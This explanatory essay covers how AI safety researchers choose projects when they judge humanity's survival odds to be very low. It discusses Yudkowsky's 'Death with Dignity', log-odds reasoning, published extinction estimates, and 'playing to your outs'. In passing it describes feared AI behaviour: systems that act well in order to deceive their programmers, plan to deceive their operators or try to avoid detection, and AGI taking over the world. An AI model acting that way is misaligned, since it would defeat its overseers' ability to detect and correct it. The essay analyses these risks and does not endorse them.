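# Choosing AI safety research when the chances of success look very low

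## What the odds are of, and who thinks them very low

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Part of the field works on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Some researchers in the field think humanity will probably not survive the arrival of AI far more capable than people, and a few put the chance of survival at around 1% or lower.

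Those few still have to choose what to work on. A researcher who believes the 1% figure might have to pick between a modest technical project that will probably yield a result, a long shot that would matter enormously if it worked, and a campaign for an international treaty. Funders who trust her judgement face the same choice about what to fund. The 1% figure does not settle the choice for any of them, partly because people use figures like this for several different probabilities.

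### Why some researchers expect alignment to fail

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, made a long and detailed case for expecting alignment to fail in his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, which is on MIRI's website.

Yudkowsky attributes nearly all of the danger to having to get the important things right on the first critical try. Engineers normally learn from failures, but once a system is capable enough to kill everyone, a mistake about its goals would leave nobody to learn from it. Engineers can study weaker systems for as long as they like, but he doubts that these are good practice, because some problems may appear only in strong systems, such as behaving well in order to deceive the programmers.

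Time is short as well. Computing hardware spreads and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he guesses that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too. A careful company that stops at a weak, safe system therefore gains little, since a less careful one will build the stronger system later. On the competition between companies there is now some testimony from inside. Jacob Coxon, who left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI, wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026). (Superintelligence is AI that outdoes the best humans at every mental task.)

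Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible, and that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He would count the problem as solved if anyone at all survived. The essay's arguments are not backed by measurements, and they depend heavily on the claim that experience with weaker systems will not carry over to the first dangerous one. Someone who thinks it will mostly carry over can accept much of the rest and estimate a far higher chance of success.

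### Three probabilities that people confuse

Suppose the researcher is building a tool to detect when an AI system is lying. Her "chance of success" could mean three things: the chance that humanity gets through the arrival of very capable AI without an existential catastrophe, the chance that the tool detects lies as designed, or the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe it would not have avoided without the tool.

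A researcher could consistently give humanity a 1% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe and her safety tool a 90% chance of working, because a company might ignore a working tool's alarms, or the tool might guard against only one of twenty ways of failing. If humanity's chance is 1% with the tool and would be 0.99% without it, and the tool never does harm, then the project has a 0.01% chance, or one in ten thousand, of making the difference.

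A more optimistic colleague puts humanity's chance at 90% even without the tool, but considers the design so speculative that it has only a 2% chance of working. The tool matters only if it works and humanity would otherwise have failed. If these two things are independent, and a working tool would be enough to turn failure into success, its chance of making the difference is 2% of 10%, or 0.2%. That is twenty times her figure, for a project he thinks is forty-five times less likely to work.

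A project makes the difference only if it works and humanity survives, so the chance that it makes the difference cannot exceed the chance of either. If a researcher puts humanity's chance of survival at 1%, with her own project already counted in, she must put the chance that her project saves the world at 1% or less.

Projects can also do damage, for instance by speeding up an AI race or giving false reassurance. A funder should want to know the chance that a project saves humanity minus the chance that it dooms humanity, which equals humanity's chance of survival with the project minus its chance without it. People rarely state this number. The widely reported figures are all about whether humanity survives, and a low chance of survival doesn't by itself show that a particular project won't work.

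### Odds, bits and the logistic curve

Very small percentages are awkward to compare, so several writers in this debate prefer odds. Odds are the chance of success, p, divided by the chance of failure, 1 − p, so a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. Log odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, they are measured in bits, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit.

| Chance of success | Odds | Log odds, in bits | Chance after one more bit |
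|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 66.7% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −3.17 | 18.2% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.63 | 1.98% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −9.96 | 0.20% |

The formula p = 1 / (1 + 2^(−b)) converts b bits back to a chance. Its graph, the logistic success curve, is S-shaped: nearly flat near 0%, steepest at 50%, and flat again towards 100%. The slope is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and just under 0.01 when p is 1%. One bit therefore adds almost 17 percentage points in the top row of the table but only a tenth of a point in the bottom row. When the chance is very small, it nearly equals the odds, so one more bit, which doubles the odds, roughly doubles the chance.

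Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) introduced the idea through an invented conversation about a start-up building drones that buy and sell goods in poor countries. The company's head takes no real interest in security, and an investor begs an expert to talk to him. The expert replies that the odds against the project are perhaps 1,000,000 to 1, and that some tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1. As percentages, both chances of success round to 0.0%. She adds that a project starting at 15% would be on the useful part of the curve, where it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

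Converted into bits, the tactful advice in her example is worth about 2.3. Going from 15% to 30% takes only about 1.3 bits, and going from 15% to 80% takes about 4.5. The drone example concerns whether a single project works. In 2022 Yudkowsky applied the same curve to a different probability, that of humanity surviving.

The curve is indisputable because it only changes the units, but it often comes with a disputable assumption that a given amount of work adds about the same number of bits wherever one starts. This is reasonable if success needs many separate things to go right, because improving the chance of any one of them by half then improves the overall chance by half, however small it is. It is less reasonable if a single obstacle accounts for most of the danger. A treaty that raised the chance of success from 1% to 20% would add about 4.6 bits, but drafting half of it would not achieve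 part of that gain. So the curve shows how much a bit raises the chance of success at each point, which bears on whether a small chance is worth working for, but it cannot show how much work a bit takes.

### Who gives which figure

The lowest estimate is Yudkowsky's. In April 2022 he wrote that doubling humanity's chances of survival would take them "from 0% to 0%". He didn't give a more precise figure or a date. He cannot have meant exactly zero, because he went on to measure contributions in bits, each of which is a doubling of the chance of survival, and doubling zero still gives zero.

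His institute's formal position is conditional. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods, but that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert it. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told Persuasion that the title of his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, means that if somebody builds superintelligence, the most likely result is that everybody dies. According to Mail.ru's Russian summary of a London *Times* report, he puts the chance of extinction at 95% or more if AI development continues at its current pace.

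In October 2026 he instead gave an estimate with a time limit, "more than 50% that we don't have a decade", according to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*. Mint reported from the same interview that he does not think extinction is inevitable and wants a halt to training general-purpose AI.

The 95% and the "more than 50%" are consistent because the 95% applies only if somebody builds superintelligence by present methods. Suppose, as an illustration, that Soares thought there was a 60% chance of that happening within ten years, and a 95% chance that everyone would die if it did. The chance of extinction that way within the decade would then be 57%. Most of the remaining 43% is the chance that nobody builds it in time, either because governments intervene or because the work takes longer.

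"Over 50%" is also far from "near 100%". If extinction within ten years is 51% likely, the chance of surviving the decade is 49%, almost exactly at the steepest point of the curve. If extinction is 99% likely, that chance is 1%, more than six bits lower in log-odds. Soares's words are consistent with both. They also don't give his estimate of humanity's chance of surviving altogether, which can be no higher than its chance of surviving the decade and may be lower, because the dangerous system could arrive in year eleven.

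Two other people are often cited alongside him, and both give much lower figures for the risk. In September 2026, the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, about someone else's estimate of a greater than 10% chance that AI kills all humans, potentially within a decade. NDTV reported in *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* that he called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and said it would be very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%. He also insisted that nobody knows how to give a sensible number.

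His figures have varied with the question. MIRI quotes him giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years and, in April 2024, more than 50% for "the existential threat", with no time period specified. His estimate of the timing has also shortened. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reports that he first said 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, then perhaps ten or less.

The number put to Hinton came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger had written that week that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade", and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026). *‘AI could kill all humans’* (Financial Express, 2026) adds that this is his own view, not an official Anthropic estimate, and that he considers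 the risk from today's models low. In the same exchange, his colleague Samuel Marks referred to extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", which covers more than extinction alone.

These warnings understandably alarmed many people. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years still leaves a 90% chance of surviving that decade, or about 3.2 bits above even odds. A researcher who puts humanity's chance of survival at 1% is 6.6 bits below even odds. She can cite Hinton and Hubinger as evidence that serious people take extinction seriously, but their figures don't support her estimate. They don't rule it out either, since "over 10%" sets only a lower limit on the risk and neither man was speaking of what happens after the decade ends.

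Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that a percentage from a company's alignment lead sounds to the public like an expert measurement but isn't one, because nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a track record of predicting one. Hinton more or less concedes the point. Surveys and forecasting panels pool many such judgements, but pooling them doesn't create a track record. It seems right to treat every figure here as a personal judgement, useful for telling "probably fine" from "probably not" but of little use for telling 1% from 0.1%. The objection applies equally to people who are confident that the risk is tiny, and researchers still have to choose a project.

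### Four answers

People who take the possibility of very low odds seriously have given four main answers about what to do. Yudkowsky's is to "die with dignity", which means continuing to add what one can to humanity's log odds of survival without expecting to win or pretending that the odds are better than they are. Others prefer to "play to their outs", a phrase from card games, which means choosing work based on the unlikely developments that would still let a losing side win. A third group thinks the odds are not that low, and that researchers should plan as they would for any hard problem they have a fair chance of solving. The fourth answer, which is now MIRI's, is to stop the development of superintelligence, because its supporters do not expect alignment to be solved first.

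## Yudkowsky's proposal to die with dignity

Yudkowsky proposed dying with dignity in an essay he posted on 1 April 2022 on LessWrong, the community blog he founded. He meant nearly all of it, even though he posted it on April Fools' Day. Some readers mistook it for advice to give up.

### The case for changing the goal

Yudkowsky starts with the state of the research. MIRI had not solved alignment and knew it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had complicated schemes that Yudkowsky thought had no chance of working before DeepMind, Google's AI company, destroyed the world. Chris Olah was working on interpretability, which means studying the numbers inside an AI system to find out what it is doing. At the rate things were going, Yudkowsky expected this work to produce at best a very speculative warning that a new system might be planning to deceive its operators.

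He then imagines what the company would do with the warning. The managers ask how they should respond, and whoever raised the alarm can't tell them, because detecting a plot doesn't show anyone how to build a system that won't plot. The managers carry on, reasoning that they can't be certain the system means it, that their competitors are close behind, and that nothing will help anyway if the pessimists are right, and soon the worrying signal disappears.

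Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both understood the danger and stopped, he thought Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

When the chance of survival is this low, even doubling it leaves it close to 0%. Somebody who cares only about whether humanity survives can work for years without seeing any result, and may reasonably wonder why she bothers. Yudkowsky offers her a goal she can reach, which is to help humanity die with slightly more dignity than it would have without her. He mainly intends this to change how she feels about the work.

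*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a restatement by a sympathetic reader, explains why Yudkowsky would change people's goal rather than their beliefs. People who think success is out of reach often do nothing, even when some action would still give them the best available chance. Changing that habit of mind is very hard. They could instead persuade themselves that some plan will probably work, but beliefs depend on one another, so one false belief soon leads to bad predictions and silly decisions elsewhere. A new goal leaves their beliefs about the world intact. It does harm only where it recommends something different from the old goal, and whether that happens depends on how one measures dignity.

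### Dignity points

Yudkowsky measures dignity in humanity's log odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds earns one dignity point, or one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore earns about one point, as does raising it from 1% to 2% or from one third to one half. He adds, less seriously, that anyone who earns humanity one point personally dies with a hundred.

Dignity points add up. If humanity's chance of survival is 0.1% and each project doubles the odds, three projects would raise the chance to about 0.8%, and ten would raise it to just over 50%. With enough dignity, humanity would probably survive. Yudkowsky accepts this in principle but tells readers not to get their hopes up. He expects a handful of projects to double the odds a few times between them, followed by a run of bad news and then extinction.

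Yudkowsky measures dignity by the log odds of survival, which go up whenever the chance of survival goes up, so a researcher choosing between two projects will pick the same one whether she wants to maximise dignity or survival. This answers the suspicion that dignity is only about dying well. Even *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the aim of maximising log odds for the sake of argument, and objects to the mindset.

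A researcher comparing projects by Yudkowsky's measure should average humanity's possible chances of survival first and convert the result to log odds afterwards, because his definition refers to humanity's overall chance. Suppose that chance is 1%. One project will certainly double the odds, and another has a 10% chance of raising humanity's chance of survival to 50% and otherwise does nothing. The first project leaves the overall chance at just under 2%, and the second leaves it at 5.9%, about three times as high. In log odds, the first gains 1 bit and the second about 2.6. If the researcher instead works out the bits for each outcome and then averages them, the second project scores only 0.66 and looks worse than the first. Someone who adds up "expected dignity points" this way will favour small, safe projects, which is unlikely to be what Yudkowsky intended.

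### What to work on

Yudkowsky's first piece of advice is to attempt the real problems, and MIRI is his example. He considers its work on alignment a failure but doesn't regret it. Nobody could be sure the problem was too hard until someone tried, and it might have needed only a serious effort. He would have found it much sadder to reach the end without knowing. The alternative, as he saw it, was for researchers to choose easy, irrelevant problems and enjoy an illusion of progress while nobody tried the hard ones.

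He had made the same complaint in September 2021, in an online chat with mostly anonymous guests, which MIRI published that November. He said that people like projects they know will succeed and produce a publishable paper, and that this preference rules out real research at the first step. He asked whether work in the field would still be useful with superintelligent systems and whether it taught him anything he could not have said before the paper was written, and he judged that most of it failed both tests. He thought Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, but so few people were even trying to have such ideas that he thought ten more people like Christiano might get something right.

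One of the guests objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that their real disagreement was probably about how much time was left and how hard alignment was. This seems fair, since small results can build on each other over thirty years in a way they can't over five. But a high chance of success isn't evidence that a project is useless. A dull, reliable tool for detecting when AI systems lie earns dignity points if companies would use it and it would still work on the systems that matter. A researcher should think more about what would change if her project succeeded than about whether success would impress anyone.

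Yudkowsky also values work that might produce a warning, even one he expects people to ignore. His example is Olah. Yudkowsky writes that if Olah had never existed, it would be much more likely that nobody even tried to read a dangerous system's intentions. He thinks that outcome would look worst on humanity's tombstone. It would look better if somebody had made a heroic attempt at a warning, even if it failed because the newest system stored its numbers in a slightly different format, and better still if the managers had heard a clear warning and found reasonable-sounding excuses to go ahead.

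An action earns dignity points only if it had some chance beforehand of improving humanity's log odds of survival. A warning that the managers were certain to ignore, and that nobody else would act on, would earn none, even if it was heroic and would look good on a tombstone. The chance of making a difference can be very small, though. Suppose that humanity's chance of survival is 0.1% without Olah's work, that the work has a 10% chance of producing a clear warning, that the managers then have a 5% chance of stopping, and that stopping has a 5% chance of saving everyone. The work adds only 0.025 percentage points, but that raises humanity's chance by a quarter, which is worth about a third of a dignity point.

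In other MIRI conversations from late 2021, Yudkowsky graded failures in much the same way. He was discussing whether developers who trained a system to accept correction would check that the training carried over to harder situations held back for testing. He thought it undignified to run the check, see bad behaviour and go ahead anyway, and worse never to have thought of a check. At the other extreme, developers might notice an early system trying to avoid detection, recognise that the pessimists had predicted this, and back off. He called this dying with "unrealistic amounts of dignity", since he expected developers to congratulate themselves on the system's good behaviour instead.

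Yudkowsky's remaining advice is to prepare for good luck. He is sure that his model of AI is wrong somewhere. Such errors usually mean that the outcome will be worse than expected. When engineers misunderstand rocketry, their rocket usually explodes even earlier than they feared, and it rarely lands on target with half its fuel left. Occasionally, though, a surprise breaks the model in humanity's favour. He calls this a miracle, although it need not be fantastically improbable. He thinks that the people best placed to use a miracle will be those who have worked seriously on the mainline, the course of events that is most likely under their own model.

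His most concrete suggestion for this, in the 2021 chat, was a group of vetted, trustworthy people who could run large machine-learning projects without publishing the results. If somebody finds a way to align a powerful system, applying it will take time, and he thought the leading developer might have two years at most before others caught up. If that developer had published its earlier work, a competitor might catch up in only three months. A company that becomes secretive only once everyone can see the danger has acted too late, so he wanted to build the group immediately, before anyone knew what it would be for.

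Yudkowsky wasn't sure how to do it. He could imagine working with five particular people at Anthropic, walled off from the rest of the company, or with a closed section inside DeepMind. When a guest suggested Redwood Research, an alignment organisation then a couple of months old, he said he hadn't ruled it out but that it had not yet shown the necessary skill in building AI systems. In April 2022, Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, took up the idea of preparing for luck. He proposed turning a group like Redwood into one of the world's best at running machine-learning experiments, and working out in advance what evidence would show that a piece of good luck was real.

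A funder who puts the chance of survival at 40% could support most of this as readily as one who puts it at 1%, since skilled and trustworthy teams are useful either way. The secrecy is harder to judge, because other researchers can't check or build on safety results they never see.

A researcher who accepts Yudkowsky's proposal still has to estimate how many dignity points her own project would earn. When a guest at the 2021 chat asked Yudkowsky how he would redirect everyone's research if he were dictator, he began with "I don't know." Later he asked what other people were supposed to do about alignment when he wasn't sure what to try himself. Someone who disagrees with him about how AI works can accept the whole proposal and choose quite different projects.

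### How hard to work

Yudkowsky says that anyone who fights a little longer dies with a little more dignity. He rejects the idea that dying with dignity means dying calmly, because calm acceptance would not improve humanity's log odds of survival. He says he fought hardest when he thought humanity's chance was around 50%, and that he burned himself out to some degree but doesn't regret it. By 2022 he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard, mainly because effort changes the probability of survival most when that probability is near 50%, where the logistic curve is steepest.

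That is true of the chance of survival but not of the log odds. As he points out himself, the curve becomes a straight line on a log-odds scale, so it is equally steep everywhere. Suppose that a year of his work adds a tenth of a bit to humanity's log odds of survival, whatever they were before. At even odds, the year raises the chance of survival by about 1.7 percentage points. At 1%, it raises it by about 0.07 points, roughly a twenty-fourth as much. Yet both years earn a tenth of a dignity point. Someone who cared only about dignity points would have no reason to slow down as the odds got worse, unless the work had become less productive or required more sacrifice.

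Yudkowsky does acknowledge that nobody can work at full stretch forever, and says he borrowed against his future to do it for as long as he did. That is a good reason to rest whatever the odds of success. He also says that he has already earned a lot of dignity and can be kind to himself, which makes sense if a person can have enough dignity, but not if the aim is to get as much as possible.

The easiest way to reconcile all this is to suppose that Yudkowsky still cares about survival and uses dignity points to keep going. He says as much when he writes that his utility function, meaning what he ultimately values, "isn't up for grabs". If so, he is right to sacrifice less of his health to the problem when the odds are worse. A researcher can then use the points to rank the projects open to her this year, but not to decide whether to give up her weekends, because that depends on how much her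 work changes the actual chance of survival. On that question, pursuing dignity and pursuing survival lead to different choices, which is the risk raised in the sympathetic restatement.

### How much of it was a joke

The essay's title announced "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. Near the end, an imaginary reader asks whether the essay is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, then calls it a preview of what he might need to say if matters ever got that desperate. The reader is relieved, then confused, and asks whether to believe the essay is a joke or serious. Yudkowsky tells the reader to work out what is true and let nothing else influence the decision.

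Bensinger cleared up most of the confusion in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. Only the title and that last exchange were jokes. The title was funny because neither expecting to lose nor a way of thinking about it is a strategy. Everything else was Yudkowsky's honest view, in his usual colourful style, and was not a sign of despair to come. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity or to share his pessimism.

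His earlier use of the phrase supports this. In MIRI's September 2021 chat, which had no connection to April Fools' Day, he had already said that the way to prepare for a lucky surprise was probably "trying to die with more dignity on the mainline". Pessimism was not new at MIRI either. Bensinger recalled that in 2014 Soares had given something like a 5% chance of building adequate safeguards into advanced AI, although he was more hopeful for a while afterwards. In January 2024, MIRI quoted the "incredibly grim" outlook from Yudkowsky's chat in a strategy update as an example of how dire it thought the situation was.

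TIME (2023) apparently missed the joke in the title, reporting that Yudkowsky had "admitted defeat" and that MIRI was changing its mission. The first claim is understandable, given how he described humanity's prospects, but the second is wrong.

Bensinger also said he had surveyed MIRI's researchers about a year earlier. Only five answered, and he warned that they might not be typical. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. By the two highest estimates, doubling the odds of survival would still leave humanity very likely to die. By the other three, it would raise the chance of survival from about a third to about a half, so those researchers could simply hope for survival and didn't need a substitute goal.

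### What he has said since

Yudkowsky kept using the idea of dignity after 2022, including in politics. In 2023 he wrote an article for TIME calling for a halt to further AI training. The next day, an interviewer asked him why he had bothered, since governments probably wouldn't agree. He said he had assumed a halt had no popular support until friends told him otherwise, and that not even trying seemed foolish and lacking in dignity.

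Yudkowsky's expectations do not seem to have improved. Lawfare, discussing the book he wrote with Soares, described his pessimism as stable since 2022. In December 2025, *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* described how he copes with the approaching end of the world, which he still considered the default outcome. He dislikes drama, tries to remember that the story is not about him, and has simply decided to stay sane. He writes that going mad because the world is ending would be a cliché and "beneath my dignity", using the word in its everyday sense of self-command rather than as something measured in log odds.

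Then in April 2026 Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which has a very different tone. He calls for an international ban on developing AI any further towards superintelligence, and near the end he writes, "So let's not die! Let's save everyone!" Neither of these essays mentions the one from 2022.

Yudkowsky has changed his mind most about what kind of solution to look for. In 2021 he told his guests that the difficulty was technical, and asked what use a two-year delay would be if everyone died at the end of it. In 2022 he wrote that the problem was not primarily social or political. By 2026 he thought that only law could solve it. One reason may be that politicians had surprised him. He had told the backers of a national ban on new data centres that a superintelligence in another country would kill people just as easily, and they later added limits on chip exports. He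 was amazed that his words might have had any effect.

Caring about humanity's log odds of survival is compatible with either view, because treaties and theorems can both improve them. But the 2026 argument should make people more careful about awarding dignity points for partial success. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought it would be more dignified if DeepMind and Anthropic backed off, even if Facebook then destroyed the world. In 2026 he points out that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, and that everyone would still die, only slightly later. On the log-odds definition, a partial halt earns points only if it makes a complete halt more likely or if something useful could happen in the extra time.

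## Playing to your outs

People who are losing at Magic: The Gathering, a two-player card game, often protect what they have left. This gains them a turn or two, but they have no use for the extra time and lose anyway. *Playing Ahead, Playing Behind* (2015), a strategy article from the game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, recommends that they instead look for their outs, the cards or events that could still win them the game, and play as if one of them will come.

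The article's example is a 2006 tournament semi-final between Craig Jones and Olivier Ruel. Jones had six life points left and Ruel had seven, and a player who reaches zero loses. Jones held Char, a card that deals four damage to any target and two to whoever plays it. The obvious move was to kill Ruel's best creature, which would have slowed Ruel's attack, but the publisher judges that Jones would still have lost a few turns later. Jones instead let the creatures hit him, which took him down to three, and used Char on Ruel. This left Ruel with three points and Jones with one. Jones would lose on the next attack unless the next card he drew was Lightning Helix, which deals three damage. He drew it and won.

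Davis, in *Playing From Behind*, puts the chance that Jones would miss at more than 90%. If, say, four of the 44 cards left in Jones's deck were Lightning Helix, the gamble had a 9% chance of winning. Davis thinks the safe-looking move could also have won, but only if Jones drew a damage spell and then a strong creature while Ruel drew nothing useful for several turns. Jones was right to gamble as long as the chance of that happening was below 9%.

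The publisher also argues that playing to an out has no downside. Suppose a player can win only by drawing End Hostilities, which destroys every creature in play. If she prepares for it and doesn't draw it, she loses, as she would have anyway, but if she does draw it, her preparations may win her the game. This holds whether her deck contains four copies or one. The argument works because all losses count the same in Magic and because she knows which cards are in her deck. Davis adds that a player who can still win by safer means should do so.

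### Ladish's version

Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, applied the idea to existential risk in April 2022, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He accepts the premises of Yudkowsky's essay for the sake of argument, and says that dying with dignity and playing to your outs are identical strategies. He objects to the phrase "dying with dignity" because it makes him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting, whereas a good Magic player who is far behind is still careful and engaged.

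He expects that playing to humanity's outs will mostly mean looking for them, since nobody has a list. People might search for alignment methods that could work, for exceptionally talented researchers, or for policies that would allow more time and make the race between AI developers less intense. He doesn't want anyone to bet on one clever scheme and wait for it to succeed. When readers pressed him, he said that he didn't currently know of any outs, but was working on things that an out might require and hoping that somebody would find one.

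Ladish thinks that any plan likely to succeed will need several things to go right. A researcher may reasonably work on one of them even if she doubts that the rest will happen in time. For example, she might build a lie detector for AI, because any plan that relies on companies stopping when their systems deceive them needs a way to detect the deception.

He contrasts this with relying on "comfortable improbabilities", Yudkowsky's name for unlikely assumptions that people adopt because their own plans would work if the assumptions were true. The two can be hard to tell apart, since the toolmaker also needs something unlikely to happen. It helps to ask what the work does if the assumption is false, a test that a reader of Ladish's post suggested in effect. An unused lie detector does little harm, but other plans do a lot. Suppose that humanity's chance of survival is 1%, and that a plan rests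 on an assumption with a 5% chance of being true. The plan raises humanity's chance to 10% if the assumption is true, and halves it to 0.5% if the assumption is false. The overall chance is then 0.975%, slightly worse than if nobody had tried, although somebody who thinks only about the case in which the assumption holds will see a tenfold improvement.

### Nobody knows all the outs

Joe Collman replied that the difference between Magic and life needed far more emphasis. In life, something that looks like an out may not be one, and a person may think of only a small share of the outs that exist. If she plays to those, she will feel that she is playing to all of them, and she may ruin others without noticing. For instance, a researcher who publicly breaks with every AI company to help a treaty campaign may lose the contacts through which a company would have adopted her safety method.

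Another reader pointed out that one of humanity's outs may be that the situation is less bad than it looks. A player in that position should usually make ordinary good moves, because a desperate gamble could throw away a game she was not losing. This reader would drop the phrase "playing to your outs", because the advice seemed to amount to learning more about the state of the game.

Ladish agreed that outs are hard to find, but thought that anyone trying to gain dignity points had the same difficulty. He expected that in most futures where humanity wins, some people will have found outs and played to them. If Yudkowsky was right, the main trouble was that humanity had no outs and people were mistaking their plans for outs.

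Magic players sometimes have no outs. Star City Games' *Winning Games You've Lost* describes a player who needs to draw three more damage cards when her opponent will kill her in two turns, and recommends that she concede. She can be sure she has no outs because she knows every card in her deck. Nobody has comparable knowledge of humanity's situation, so Collman's point also counts against giving up.

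Ladish admitted that he knew of no outs, which makes another reader's reply more relevant. That reader compared the most promising plans to programmers tidying all their code when they can't find the bugs. For work like that, "Which plan is more dignified?" might be easier to answer than "Which plan is more likely to save us?", because two plans may both seem to leave the chance of survival at zero. Much of what Ladish recommends, such as finding talented people and buying time, is general work of this kind. It would help with many outs, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and it closely resembles Yudkowsky's advice to prepare for a miracle without knowing what it will be.

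The card-game advice is riskier for a player who can't see her outs. Wizards of the Coast tells her to complicate the game, because surprises give her more chances to recover. For AI, one of Ladish's readers instead recommended avoiding anything questionable or elaborate, since it is as likely to do harm as good. That seems wiser for people who are unsure how badly humanity is losing, because surprises can also ruin a winnable game.

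Collman worried most about harmful plans, because doing huge damage is much easier than solving the problem. Even if Ladish's post encouraged most readers to do useful work, the harm done by a few who concluded that they had to do something dangerous could outweigh the good. Ladish called this a legitimate concern, but thought that people inclined to rash, destructive plans are usually bad at carrying them out. His example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, is not very reassuring, since the cult killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

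The claim that playing to an out has no downside is also false outside the game, where some losses are worse than others. One reader imagined a drastic, expensive action that might be worth a lot of pain if it improved humanity's chance of survival by 2%, but might not be if it improved that chance by only 0.02%. A Magic player would play to an out that improved her chance of winning by either amount if it were the best she had.

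### A hundred players at one table

A Magic player makes all the decisions for her side. One reader tried to picture a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership, and expected them to do "a bunch of random stuff that is often at cross-purposes". For example, one group might want to keep alignment results secret so that a careful developer keeps its lead, while another wants to publish them so that every developer can use them.

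There is some merit in a hundred people trying different things. If each pursues a separate out with an independent 0.1% chance of saving humanity, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%. But if each project reduces every other project's chance by 1% of its value, the combined chance falls to about 3.6%. A researcher choosing an out should therefore consider both how likely her project is to succeed and how it would affect other people's projects.

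Ladish replied to other parts of this reader's comment but not to the point about coordination. He said a bigger problem was people not trying to come up with good plans at all. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant criticism of plans had hurt their motivation. That may well be true, but more people making plans would make coordination harder.

### Making people smarter

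Several of the outs Ladish's readers suggested would mainly gain time. One was a new Luddite movement that slows AI research for ten years, and another was an accident damaging enough to let governments restrict the industry. TsviBT's *FAQ* (2026), posted on LessWrong in August, is about how to use that time. TsviBT used to work on alignment and regrets not having spent the past decade on human intelligence amplification (using technology to make people much smarter).

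He thinks alignment is held back by a shortage of deep, careful insight, which money can't buy directly. He compares solving it within 15 years to the ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon in 15 years. Much cleverer people might solve it. If even they couldn't, they might find a way to keep a ban on dangerous AI in force, or persuade society not to take the risk.

His preferred method is reprogenetics, which means choosing or changing the genes of future children. Researchers can use data on the genes and abilities of living people to decide which genes to choose, but they would still have to develop much of the laboratory technique. Making adults cleverer would be quicker if anyone knew how, but he expects finding out to take decades of slow experiments on brains. If somebody set up an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to make adults cleverer, he says he would probably leave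 reprogenetics and join.

Children take 15 or 20 years to grow up, and many people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. TsviBT defines AGI as AI that can learn and improve itself well enough that it would probably take over the world soon after somebody built it. He concedes that reprogenetics is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but he doubts that anyone should be more than about 80% confident that it will. He thinks today's systems got most of their abilities by copying what people had already worked out, so their rapid progress doesn't show that researchers have found most of the ideas AGI needs.

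One commenter replied that this case had weakened now that AI systems were discovering new theorems. TsviBT answered that he had never expressed much doubt about AI proving theorems. He didn't say what achievement would change his mind.

### What ten years would be worth

TsviBT also argues that amplification is worth speeding up even for people who expect AGI soon. In TsviBT's calculation, AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already, its arrival kills everyone, and amplification ends the danger for good once it is ready. Humanity then has a 12.9% chance (0.95^40) of surviving until year 40 and a 7.7% chance (0.95^50) of surviving until year 50, so having amplification ready in year 40 instead of year 50 saves humanity in an extra 5.2% of cases.

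TsviBT gives the figures for 5% and 10% a year. The table adds a lower and a higher rate.

| Chance of AGI each year | Chance of reaching year 40 | Chance of reaching year 50 | Gain from a rescue ten years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44.6% | 36.4% | 8.2 points |
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 0.013% | 0.0014% | 0.01 points |

If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, it will more likely than not arrive within seven years, but the earlier rescue still adds about a percentage point to humanity's chance of survival. At 20% a year the gain almost disappears, so the argument applies to people who expect AGI soon but not to those who are nearly certain it will come soon.

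A pause in AI development makes amplification more valuable. TsviBT points out that if a pause stops AGI completely while work on amplification continues, a year of pause removes one dangerous year, just as finishing a year earlier does. A pause and faster work also reinforce each other. In the 10% case with a 20-year pause added, finishing in year 40 instead of year 50 means living through 20 dangerous years instead of 30, and the gain from finishing earlier rises from 1 point to about 8. Someone who expects AGI soon therefore has a much better reason to work on amplification if she also expects a long pause.

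### What the calculation takes for granted

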